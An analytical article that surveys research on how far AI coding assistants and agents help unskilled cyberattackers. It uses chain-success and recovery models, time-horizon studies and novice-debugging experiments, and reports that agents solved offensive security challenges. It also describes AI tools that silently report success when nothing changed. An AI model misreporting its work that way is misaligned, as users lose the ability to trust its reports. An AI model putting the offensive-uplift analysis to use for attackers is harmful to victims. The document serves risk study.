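# How Much Does AI Unreliability Limit What Unskilled Attackers Can Do?

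## What the question is and why skill matters

AI systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working programs from requests in ordinary language. Most people who use them this way have harmless aims, but some want to break into other people's computers, and some of those could not write or repair the necessary programs themselves. Such unskilled attackers, long known as "script kiddies", run attack programs written by better programmers, and criminals were selling them ready-made kits and services long before AI could program. An AI system seems to offer more than a kit because it can write a new program for each situation. But it also makes mistakes, which its user may be unable to notice or correct. Researchers disagree about how much those mistakes protect potential victims, and the evidence has changed quickly since 2025.

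A harmless example shows the problem. Someone who cannot program asks an AI for a tool that sorts ten thousand family photographs into folders by date. The program stops after a minute with an error message, having moved only some of the photographs. A programmer would read the message, look at the photograph on which the program stopped, and probably find that it had no date. Someone who cannot program can paste the message back into the AI, start again, ask somebody, or give up. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of informal writing about AI programming, found similar behaviour among "vibe coders", who build software by instructing an AI and judge the result without reading the code. They fed errors back to the AI instead of fixing them, trusted code they had not checked, and abandoned projects that became too buggy.

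The programmer in this story is capable of recovery, which means noticing that a step has failed and fixing it. An unskilled attacker needs recovery even more than the owner of the photographs does, because the target computer belongs to a stranger who has published no instructions for it and may be trying to keep intruders out.

### Measuring what AI adds

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than the same person would achieve against the same target with other available means, such as web search. An attacker who would have got in anyway with a purchased kit gains no uplift in success, however much AI the attack involved.

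Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift along these lines and propose to measure it by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing. If people without AI never succeed, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. This is the central case for unskilled attackers, but it is also where the ratio is least informative. It is infinite whether a beginner with AI succeeds once in a hundred attempts or every time, so it doesn't measure how much the AI's unreliability limits beginners.

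Organisations use "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses. A paper from RAND, an American research organisation, uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI testing body, now the AI Security Institute, has used it for studies of what bad actors could do with AI. OpenAI has used it for a model's improvement over an earlier one, which involves no people. A new model can beat an earlier one by a wide margin without enabling anyone to do something they could not do before.

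Even under a strict definition, uplift can be measured in three separate ways: whether more people can succeed, whether they succeed faster, and whether they can reach harder targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, uses a similar division. "Efficacy uplift" is a higher probability that an attack succeeds. "Volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks, whether from more attackers or from more attempts by each one. "Target uplift" is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims.

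AI can affect completion rates and speed differently. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a set of security challenges, half of them with AI chat tools and half without. AI access made little statistically detectable difference to how many people completed a whole challenge. Novices who completed one were 2.2 times as fast with AI, although that result could also be due to chance. The speed figure also excludes everyone whom a failure stopped from finishing.

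### How AI systems fail

Unreliability is an AI system's tendency to fail at tasks it can sometimes do, or to fail partway through long ones. It differs from incapability, which means the system can never do the task. Incapability is simpler for users to deal with because they soon learn not to use the system for that task.

Context loss means forgetting or misusing information given earlier in a conversation or task. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI coding systems build the same four small web applications, each in four stages. One was a timetable for workshop speakers, with a rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot. A later request allowed several speakers to share a slot. All three systems made that change but lost the earlier rule, so the timetable would now book the same person twice. Nothing crashed, and a user who had stopped thinking about the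 old rule had no reason to test it again.

An error loop is a run of attempted fixes that leave a fault in place or add new ones. It arises from the normal way of working, which *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) describes as a short cycle in which the user prompts the AI, runs the result, inspects it and prompts again, often pasting in the latest error. The cycle usually makes progress, but suppose a calendar application shows morning appointments a day early and evening ones on the right day. The AI adds a day to every date, which corrects the morning appointments but makes the evening ones a day late. When the user complains, the AI removes the extra day, and the first fault returns. A programmer would suspect a time zone error after the first round, but a beginner sees only two alternating faults and can tell the AI only that the application still does not work.

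Goal drift is a gradual departure from the objective the system was given. For example, a user asks for a photo gallery that loads faster. The AI starts on the image files, notices an untidy menu, rewrites it, and then adjusts the page layout to suit the new menu. The gallery ends up looking good but loads as slowly as before. Goal drift differs from context loss because the AI may still have every instruction in view. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) describes problems similar to both, tracing security holes in AI-built software to "memory", "objective" and "knowledge" defects.

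All of these failures are worse when they are silent, meaning that the system reports success or doesn't mention them. Vir and colleagues give the example of a shopping page that displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a promotional code, but doesn't change the total. The equivalent for an attacker is a program that reports success when nothing on the target has changed. In their own test applications, Vir and colleagues found 23 distinct failures, with at least one from every coding system. They could find them because they had written down beforehand what each application should do. Asking an AI to look for the faults is only a partial remedy. When Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults and prompted three models to search for them, the best model found 26, and a user who can't read code can't know that four remain.

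### Who carries out the steps

A chat assistant answers in text, so the person has to run the code, read the output and decide what to report back. If the person runs the program in the wrong place or leaves out the one line of the error message that matters, the assistant works from wrong or incomplete information. An agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself. It takes over much of the work of recovering from errors, since it sees the whole error message and can try something else before the person has noticed a problem. But the person also sees less, so a silent failure can affect more of the work before anyone catches it.

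Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that experiments test people alone, AI alone, and the two together. If the AI alone does as well as a person using it, the person is only passing along its output, and their lack of skill no longer limits the result.

Skill matters so much in this field because an attack is rarely a single act. It is usually a series of steps, called an attack chain, that must all succeed for the attacker to reach their aim. An intruder typically has to find a way in, learn what is there, gain wider access, reach the data or machine that matters and then do something with it. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so a failure ends the attack unless the attacker can notice it and recover by trying again, which takes time. Murray and colleagues assume in their models that every step must succeed, and they multiply the probabilities of each step given success in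 the step before. They call this a first approximation, because real attackers can partially succeed at a step or take steps that are helpful but not essential.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that unreliability is a lasting limit, because beginners cannot repair what breaks. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) asked three leading chat models of the time 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them, but the two best were right only about half the time and the other a third of the time. Someone with technical knowledge can discard the wrong answers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that chat assistants sped up the learning of known techniques without enabling complete novices to carry out whole attacks. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, run with newer models in late 2025 and early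 2026, nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI, which fits that view. The argument need not depend on weak models. As AI improves, the obvious faults disappear first and the remaining ones take the most knowledge to spot, while users grow more ambitious in what they ask for. On this view, beginners with better AI still get stuck, but at a different point. Lukošiūtė and Swanda did not go that far. They expected accuracy to rise, and said that a much more accurate model without safeguards might help novices more than they had estimated.

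The opposing answer is that the limit was temporary and agents have removed it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, solved every challenge from the RAND trial in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. If an agent can notice and fix errors, it no longer matters that the user can't. The pace of change also supports this answer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of security task AI can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. One small caveat is that researchers operated the agent on the RAND challenges and had to work around processes that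 hung. These workarounds were modest, but a real beginner might not have managed them.

Records of actual misuse support the same conclusion, but with less certainty. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, and they saw no sign that the users had needed to become more skilled. Four in five had used Claude Code, but users of the agent had no higher risk scores than people who only chatted, which weakens the claim that agents explain the rise. The score measures how worrying the activity was, not whether it succeeded.

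A third answer is that unreliability still limits unskilled attackers when an attack is long or the target is defended, but no longer limits them against easy targets. Sperisen and colleagues provide support for both parts of this answer. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems, whose owners have not installed the repairs for known weaknesses, "very soon, if not now". They also note that their challenges used passive targets with no defender watching, and they call for tests against people who can detect an attack and respond. Retrying is riskier against a defender, because every failed attempt is a chance to be caught. In Murray and colleagues' models of ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, AI similarly draws more attackers to small firms but hardly any more to large ones. Those figures are based largely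 on language models used in place of human experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

If AI unreliability is a lasting limit on unskilled attackers, beginners with good agents should still fail at simple targets because they can't make repairs that a programmer would find easy. If agents have removed the limit, a beginner and an expert who give the same agent the same task should get about the same result, even in a long attack. If the limit depends on the target, beginners should succeed less often when an attack requires more steps or a defender responds to it.

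### Why studies of beginners matter

The direct way to choose between these answers would be to watch unskilled attackers at work and record how often and why they fail, but hardly anyone can do this. Murray and colleagues looked for data and found that attackers publish very little. What attackers do reveal mostly concerns attacks that succeeded. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputations. An attacker who gives up after three evenings of repeated errors leaves almost no trace outside an AI company's logs, though such failures would be the best evidence that unreliability protects anyone.

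Researchers study law-abiding volunteers with little or no training in the task as stand-ins for unskilled attackers. Some of these studies concern ordinary programming. Others use safe substitutes for attacks, mainly capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants prove success by finding a hidden string of text. Vaccaro and colleagues accept such substitutes as unavoidable but warn that performance on them does not always predict what happens outside the laboratory. The studies can underestimate what attackers can do, because a volunteer works for a few hours on an assigned task, while a criminal can spend weeks on it or abandon a difficult victim for an easier one. They can also overestimate it, because the volunteer's target is known to be breakable and nobody is actively defending it.

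## How small failure rates add up over a long task

An attack chain can fail often even when each step usually works. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the first two steps is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In general, a chain of n steps that each succeed with probability p succeeds with probability pⁿ. The probabilities in this example and those that follow are illustrations, not estimates of what any real attacker or AI system can do.

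The same formula means that a small improvement in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an AI can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged it to find the longest chain of steps an AI can complete with a given chance of success, which is the logarithm of that chance divided by the logarithm of p. An AI has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the AI could finish chains ten times as long.

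The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty, and there is often more than one way to do each of them. The models by Murray and colleagues account for both. If two independent methods each work half the time and either is enough, the step succeeds 75% of the time. Finding the success rates is harder than writing the formula, because attackers publish so little about their work.

### Adding recovery

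The formula pⁿ leaves out recovery. Let r be the probability that, when a step fails, someone notices and repairs it. The step now succeeds if it works the first time, with probability p, or if it fails and the repair works, with probability (1 − p)r. Its overall chance of success is

s = p + (1 − p)r

and the chance of completing the whole chain is sⁿ.

Suppose a beginner who repairs one failure in ten (r = 0.1) and an expert who repairs eight in ten (r = 0.8) use the same AI on a ten-step chain. If p is 0.90, s is 0.91 for the beginner and 0.98 for the expert. Over ten steps, that seven-point gap gives the beginner a 39% chance of finishing and the expert an 82% chance. If p rises to 0.99, their chances of finishing rise to 91% and 98%.

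| Chance that a step works first time (p) | Steps (n) | Beginner finishes (r = 0.1) | Expert finishes (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 39% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 40% | 82% |

Repair skill matters less when the AI's success rate per step is 0.99, because there are fewer failures to repair. Ten steps produce an average of one failure at 0.90 and 0.1 failures at 0.99. Raising the rate from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore adds 52 percentage points to the beginner's chance of finishing and only 16 to the expert's. This is the simplest reason to expect more reliable AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

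Higher reliability narrows the gap between beginner and expert only if the chain stays the same length. At 0.99 reliability per step, a hundred-step chain again averages one failure, and the gap returns to almost exactly its earlier size. At either level of reliability, the expert can manage a chain about four and a half times as long as the beginner can with the same chance of finishing. Better AI can therefore put ten-step attacks within a beginner's reach and still leave hundred-step attacks mostly to experts, until per-step reliability rises again.

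The value of r may also change as AI improves. A researcher at METR, a California non-profit that tests AI systems, warned in a note (METR, 2026) that an AI needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, each taking more human labour to fix. If so, r falls as p rises. At p = 0.99, this hardly matters in a ten-step chain, since a beginner who could repair nothing would still finish 90% of the time. But in a hundred-step chain at the same p, even an expert would finish 55% of the time instead of 82% if their r dropped from 0.8 to 0.4.

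Silent failures lower r as well. Someone who notices half of all failures and can fix a fifth of those has an r of 0.1. Studies of people learning to program could show how well real beginners do.

### Trying again and choosing the target

An attacker who fails against one target can move on to another. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing against 20 targets in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. But if the attempts all succeed or fail together, for example because the AI would make the same error against every target, the chance stays at 5%.

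Tests of AI agents show that repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore did not help on about a third of the tasks. If each run had had an independent 50% chance of success, six tries would have produced at least one success on 98% of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the length of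 the task.

These results concern the same AI attempting the same task, so they apply most directly to an attacker who keeps trying one victim. A new victim is a new task, which the AI may solve every time. Switching victims should therefore help more than retrying the same one, unless the AI makes the same mistake with every victim.

Attackers who can choose their targets need less reliability than people with one fixed task. To have a 64% chance of completing a single ten-step chain, a person needs each step to succeed about 96% of the time. An attacker who tries the same chain on 20 independent targets has the same chance of succeeding at least once when each step succeeds only 74% of the time. A thief who will take anybody's money can work this way, but someone who wants one particular company's files cannot.

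Attackers can also look for easy victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, because the people who answer them are the most likely to be fooled. A polished email might bring more replies, but many would come from people who would later see through the scam. For this kind of crime, an AI's mistakes in the first message might not hurt the attacker.

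Repeated attempts still have drawbacks for attackers. In the models by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change in risk when attackers gained AI. Most of those estimates came from language models, and the reasons in their output included the danger of detection by the police and the limits of attackers' infrastructure. This is weak evidence about real criminals, but both constraints are plausible, and the calculation for 20 targets ignores them.

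### Time horizons and the half-life model

Researchers usually measure how far an AI can get by the length of a task rather than the number of steps. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

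METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and mainly used a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate. Attackers and their victims may care about other rates. To convert between rates, Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. This is the chain formula with very short steps. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, because the agent must succeed on both halves. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

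If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 to the power t/h. To find the 80% horizon, set this equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

The same calculation with 0.99 gives 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. It would also have a 5% chance of completing a task just over eight and a half hours long. An attacker who accepts one success in 20 could therefore attempt tasks about 300 times as long as someone who needs 99% reliability from the same agent could.

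Under the model, dependable performance also comes some time after an AI's first successes. The 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon. Ord calculated that this would take about four years, using METR's estimate that horizons double every seven months. If they double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for security tasks, it would take less than two and a half years.

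### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord's original evidence was that the half-life curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, not far from the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data. The fit was worse across all the agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts they would be about three times shorter.

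Ord also noticed that the people in METR's tests did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. One explanation is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that the data mixed people of different ability, so that the strongest accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

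Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

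The change makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large one far from it. With a shape of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of six seconds. On an eight-hour task, though, it would succeed 20% of the time, instead of 6% under the half-life model. The agent would therefore be less useful than the half-life model implies to a user who needs near-certainty, but more useful to an attacker who can tolerate failing against most targets.

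Neither set of extreme figures is reliable. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. The METR note estimates that measuring this horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The factor of 0.0145 is best read as a consequence of assuming a constant failure rate, not as a conversion to apply to a real agent.

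The apparent decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent would then complete 63% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of one-hour tasks. Projecting from the ten-minute result at a single constant rate gives only 6% at an hour, so the agent would seem to become more reliable as it goes on, even though its failure rate never changes within a task. The difference arises because almost all the one-hour tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a declining curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

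Repeated runs can help separate these cases, because large hidden differences between tasks make runs of the same task have the same outcome. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no sign of a falling rate, and for some of the strongest models found evidence against one. But the method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each. When the chains ended at step 24, 697 of the 800 runs got every step right. When the same chains continued to step 48, only 573 runs got the first 24 steps right. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model from another developer showed a larger drop. A longer task can therefore make an AI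 less reliable even at steps it can otherwise do. The size of the effect may be different for agents breaking into networks, since these were small models doing arithmetic.

Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also accumulate because a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but after 15 steps its total was right less than half the time. When they planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. However, Zhao's models also reasoned before answering and still did worse on longer tasks.

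In Zhao's experiment, a partial remedy was to give the model the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value. This brought its error rate back to the level of a short task. A skilled user can do something similar by checking the work so far and starting a fresh session from a correct intermediate result. A beginner can also start a fresh session, but may carry an unnoticed error into it.

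### Uneven steps, self-repair and defenders

An attack's chance of success can depend mostly on one hard step, and an average across steps can obscure this. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 30% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 27% of the time. Using the average success rate of 92% for every step would give 44%. Making the nine easy steps perfect would raise the true figure only to 30%, so an AI can improve at most of an attack without making the whole much more likely to succeed. The chance of success rises sharply if the AI then becomes reliable at the hard step, or if the attacker buys that step from another criminal.

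Longer tasks aren't steadily harder either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Completing one step can also make later ones easier. Murray and colleagues note that once an intruder has found a way to move from one computer to another, the same method may work again, so multiplying a separate chance of success for each move would overstate the attack's difficulty.

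The recovery formula changes when an agent can repair its own errors. Suppose the agent repairs 70% of its failures and the user gets a chance to fix the rest. With p at 0.90 and ten steps, the beginner's chance of finishing rises from 39% to 76%, and the expert's from 82% to 94%. The gap shrinks from 43 points to 18, even though steps work the first time no more often than before. In the failed runs that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares, newer agents were much better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. They still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, which is also where a beginner is least able to help.

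A defender can prevent some of these repairs. Suppose each failed step has a 30% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack before a repair is possible. The chance of finishing barely changes for the beginner without an agent, from 39% to 38%, because so few repairs would have worked anyway. The expert's chance falls from 82% to 64%. The chance for the beginner with the self-repairing agent falls from 76% to 61%, which removes a good part of the agent's benefit. A defender may also notice steps that succeed, which would lower all of these figures.

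Most of the tests behind measured time horizons have no defender. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, starting with access to a small network that nobody was defending. If every step was equally likely to succeed, that corresponds to a success rate of about 98.4% per step, counting any mistakes the model fixed itself as successes. AISI plans to add active defences to its future tests.

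## How beginners debug, understand and abandon programs

The recovery formula used a one in ten chance that a beginner repairs a failed step (r = 0.1), but only as an illustration. Researchers have watched real beginners debug programs, which means finding and fixing faults, or bugs, since the 1980s. Most of these beginners worked without AI, so the results mainly show what a person can contribute when the AI has failed.

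### Stopping, moving and tinkering

In 1986 the education researcher David Perkins and colleagues described what school students did when their programs in the simple languages LOGO and BASIC went wrong. They called students who gave up when they met a difficulty "stoppers", and those who kept changing the program and running it again "movers". *Learning and Teaching Programming* (Robins and colleagues, 2003), a review of research on beginners, reports that students who found errors frustrating or upsetting were likely to become stoppers.

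Movers did not always recover either. The successful ones could follow their code line by line and work out what the computer would do, which many beginners do poorly or don't attempt. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (Gale and Sentance, 2025) describes two kinds of mover who often fail to make progress. Extreme movers make changes too quickly for any to be deliberate. Tinkerers make one small change after another, hoping one will work. Tinkering sometimes succeeds, but tinkerers who don't keep track of their changes can end up with more bugs than they started with.

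A stopper who would once have given up can now paste the error message into a chat and run whatever the AI suggests, without understanding the program any better. AI might therefore turn some stoppers into tinkerers, but this would help them only when the suggestions were right.

Perkins and Martin also asked why students got stuck on things they had been learning. They found that students often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it, and could sometimes produce it after a hint. They called this knowledge "fragile". A student might have only half learned an idea, or might have learned it but not thought of it when it was needed. Others used an idea in the wrong place, or combined pieces of code in a way the language does not allow.

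Fragile knowledge matters here because a hint from an AI can help only someone who has already learned the relevant idea. A person who has taken a programming course may need just a reminder that Python lists start at position zero, but someone who has never programmed needs the AI to provide the whole fix and cannot tell whether it is a good one.

### Finding a bug and fixing it

*Debugging* (Zander, Simon and colleagues, 2008) studied 21 students from seven universities in the United States and Britain who were taking their second programming course. Each student wrote a solution to a typical introductory problem, then was given a version that ran but produced wrong results and had to repair it. Many succeeded by tracing the code by hand, switching off parts of it, printing intermediate values or testing it methodically. Some spotted bugs because a line "just didn't look right".

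A companion paper reports that the same students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those they found. They had the most trouble with wrong arithmetic and wrong loop conditions. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers for their level, but some good programmers were poor debuggers.

Finding a bug is usually harder than fixing it because the cause can be far from where its effect appears. Suppose a shop's program prints a total that is too high because a loop 20 lines earlier counts the last item twice. To find the bug, a person has to form a theory about the cause and test it, but fixing the loop may only require changing one character. *Debugging From the Student Perspective* reports that students agreed that finding bugs was harder than fixing them, and it identifies forming theories about causes as an underdeveloped skill.

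However, Gale and Sentance cite a 2005 study of university students in which two thirds of the good programmers could find errors but not fix them. In their own study, nearly all the pupils made an early change on the line that the error message pointed to, but many failed to correct the error. It is hard to know whether those pupils had found the error, since they could reach the right line without knowing what was wrong with it.

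Finding a bug is even harder when nothing reveals that there is one. In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023) gave 964 first-year students three short functions to read, each of which might contain a bug. One function was meant to average the negative numbers in a list. The students had to describe what each function was for and list any errors. They identified the bug in only 34.5% of the faulty functions, but accepted 92.8% of the sound ones. The second figure is weak evidence of skill, because a student who never noticed anything wrong would have scored 100% on the sound functions.

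AI could already find bugs better than the students. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, identified 99.2% of them. It also reported errors in more than half of the correct functions, many of them trivial, such as a poorly chosen name. A beginner who asks an AI to look for bugs may therefore get the right answer along with several distractions, and has to decide which reports to act on.

### How repairs add new bugs

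Gale and Sentance recorded how attempted repairs can make a program worse. During an ordinary lesson, 73 pupils aged about 12 to 14, who had been learning Python at school for a year at most, each tried to fix as many as five short Python programs. Each program came with a description of what it should do and the number of errors it contained, between two and four. An online editor saved a copy of the program every time a pupil ran it, producing a step-by-step record of 322 attempts.

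The pupils ended with a fully correct program in 44% of attempts. Eight of the 73 fixed every program they tried, and 26 fixed none. Although 90% of pupils removed at least one of the original errors, 95% added at least one new error, and 45% undid one of their own correct fixes.

Many pupils started changing the program before they could have understood it. In two thirds of attempts they ran it first, typically after 17 seconds, and typically ran it again 22 seconds later. Two thirds of all runs involved no change, and when pupils changed something between runs, they typically changed about two characters. Some reran the program unchanged, often within a second, and got the same error message.

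Guessing tends to add bugs because more changes will damage a faulty line than correct it. The error message may also stay the same after a bad guess, which hides the new bug. One pupil, whom Gale and Sentance call Leandro, had compared two values with a single equals sign, where Python requires a double one. He then added a colon in the wrong place on the same line. If he had corrected the equals sign next, he would have seen the same error message and might reasonably have undone the correction, thinking it was wrong.

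Pupils could also get rid of an error message without repairing the program. "Beth" deleted the line that prevented her rock, paper, scissors game from running. The game then ran, but it could never correctly announce that Player 2 had won, even if she fixed everything else. She left the change in place for the rest of her 32 runs and rated her performance as extremely good. In 182 attempts, pupils cleared one error in a way that made the program run but do the wrong thing, and 124 of those attempts ended with the program still doing something wrong.

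The 95% figure overstates the lasting damage because Gale and Sentance did not track how often pupils repaired errors they had introduced themselves. The pupils were also children, although from relatively high-performing schools. But like vibe coders, they were trying to repair programs they had not written.

### Reading code that an AI wrote

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners understand programs written by an AI. The 32 participants were students at Northeastern University in Boston who had completed one introductory Python course and no other computing course. Each did five tasks, making 160 in total.

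In each task, the student read a description of what a short function should do and predicted the correct output for three inputs. The student then read a function that Code Llama, an AI model from Meta, had written for the same problem, and predicted what it would actually output for the same inputs. Half of the functions contained bugs, and the researchers told the students that bugs were possible. A task counted as a success if the student got all three predictions right.

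Students understood 59.3% of the problem descriptions but correctly predicted what the code would do for only 32.5% of the functions. The standard was strict, and counting each prediction separately raises the second figure to about 45%. Misunderstanding the problem does not explain most of the failures, since students failed to predict what the code would do 58% of the time when they had understood the description, compared with 82% when they had not.

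The students did significantly worse on faulty code, and one of the problems shows why. The function was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list alphabetically, so "tab" and "cat" should become "bat" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "tab" and "cat". A student who assumed the code worked, without reading it properly, would get the right answer for the correct version and the wrong answer for this one.

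The students seem to have often assumed that the code worked as described. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the output they expected from the description at least once when the function produced something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Zi and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, a tendency to trust what a machine produces. If they are right, a warning that AI makes mistakes will not protect beginners on its own, since these students had been warned.

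Lack of knowledge also explained many failures. Eighteen students met Python features they did not know, and 13 were confused by standard library functions. Seven had trouble with basic ideas, such as a function that calls itself. Half of the 32 students noticed at some point that a function was wrong but could not predict what it would do. Ten of those 16 could say exactly where it departed from the description, and the other six could tell only that it had a bug. Comments in the code, its complexity and the students' previous use of AI made no clear difference, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

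The 32.5% result does not measure how often beginners can use AI-written code successfully. The students could not run the functions, which would have revealed many of the bugs immediately. The researchers also chose a set in which half the functions were faulty, while current models would get nearly all such simple problems right. But using a better model does not improve a beginner's ability to read code. When the model makes a mistake that running the program fails to reveal, a beginner who relies on reading the code is in much the same position as these students.

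### When an agent writes the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a program better if they have to write it themselves. The 54 computer science students in their analysis had been coding for 5.4 years on average, so they were not beginners. Each had 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the student's files directly or a chatbot that could not see the files and offered only general help and short examples, which the student had to adapt.

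The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program with the code hidden, apart from any snippets shown in the questions. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group correct | Chatbot group correct | Difference in standard deviations |
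|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and page elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The largest gap between the groups was in recognising their own code, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This may not matter much for repair, since someone fixing a program can look at it, but not knowing what a piece of code is for is a more serious handicap. The last type of question, about the effect of a change, was probably the closest to debugging, and the groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved.

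The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, including a new way to win and a reset button. Nobody had an agent this time, but everyone could use the chatbot for help with syntax. The former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher).

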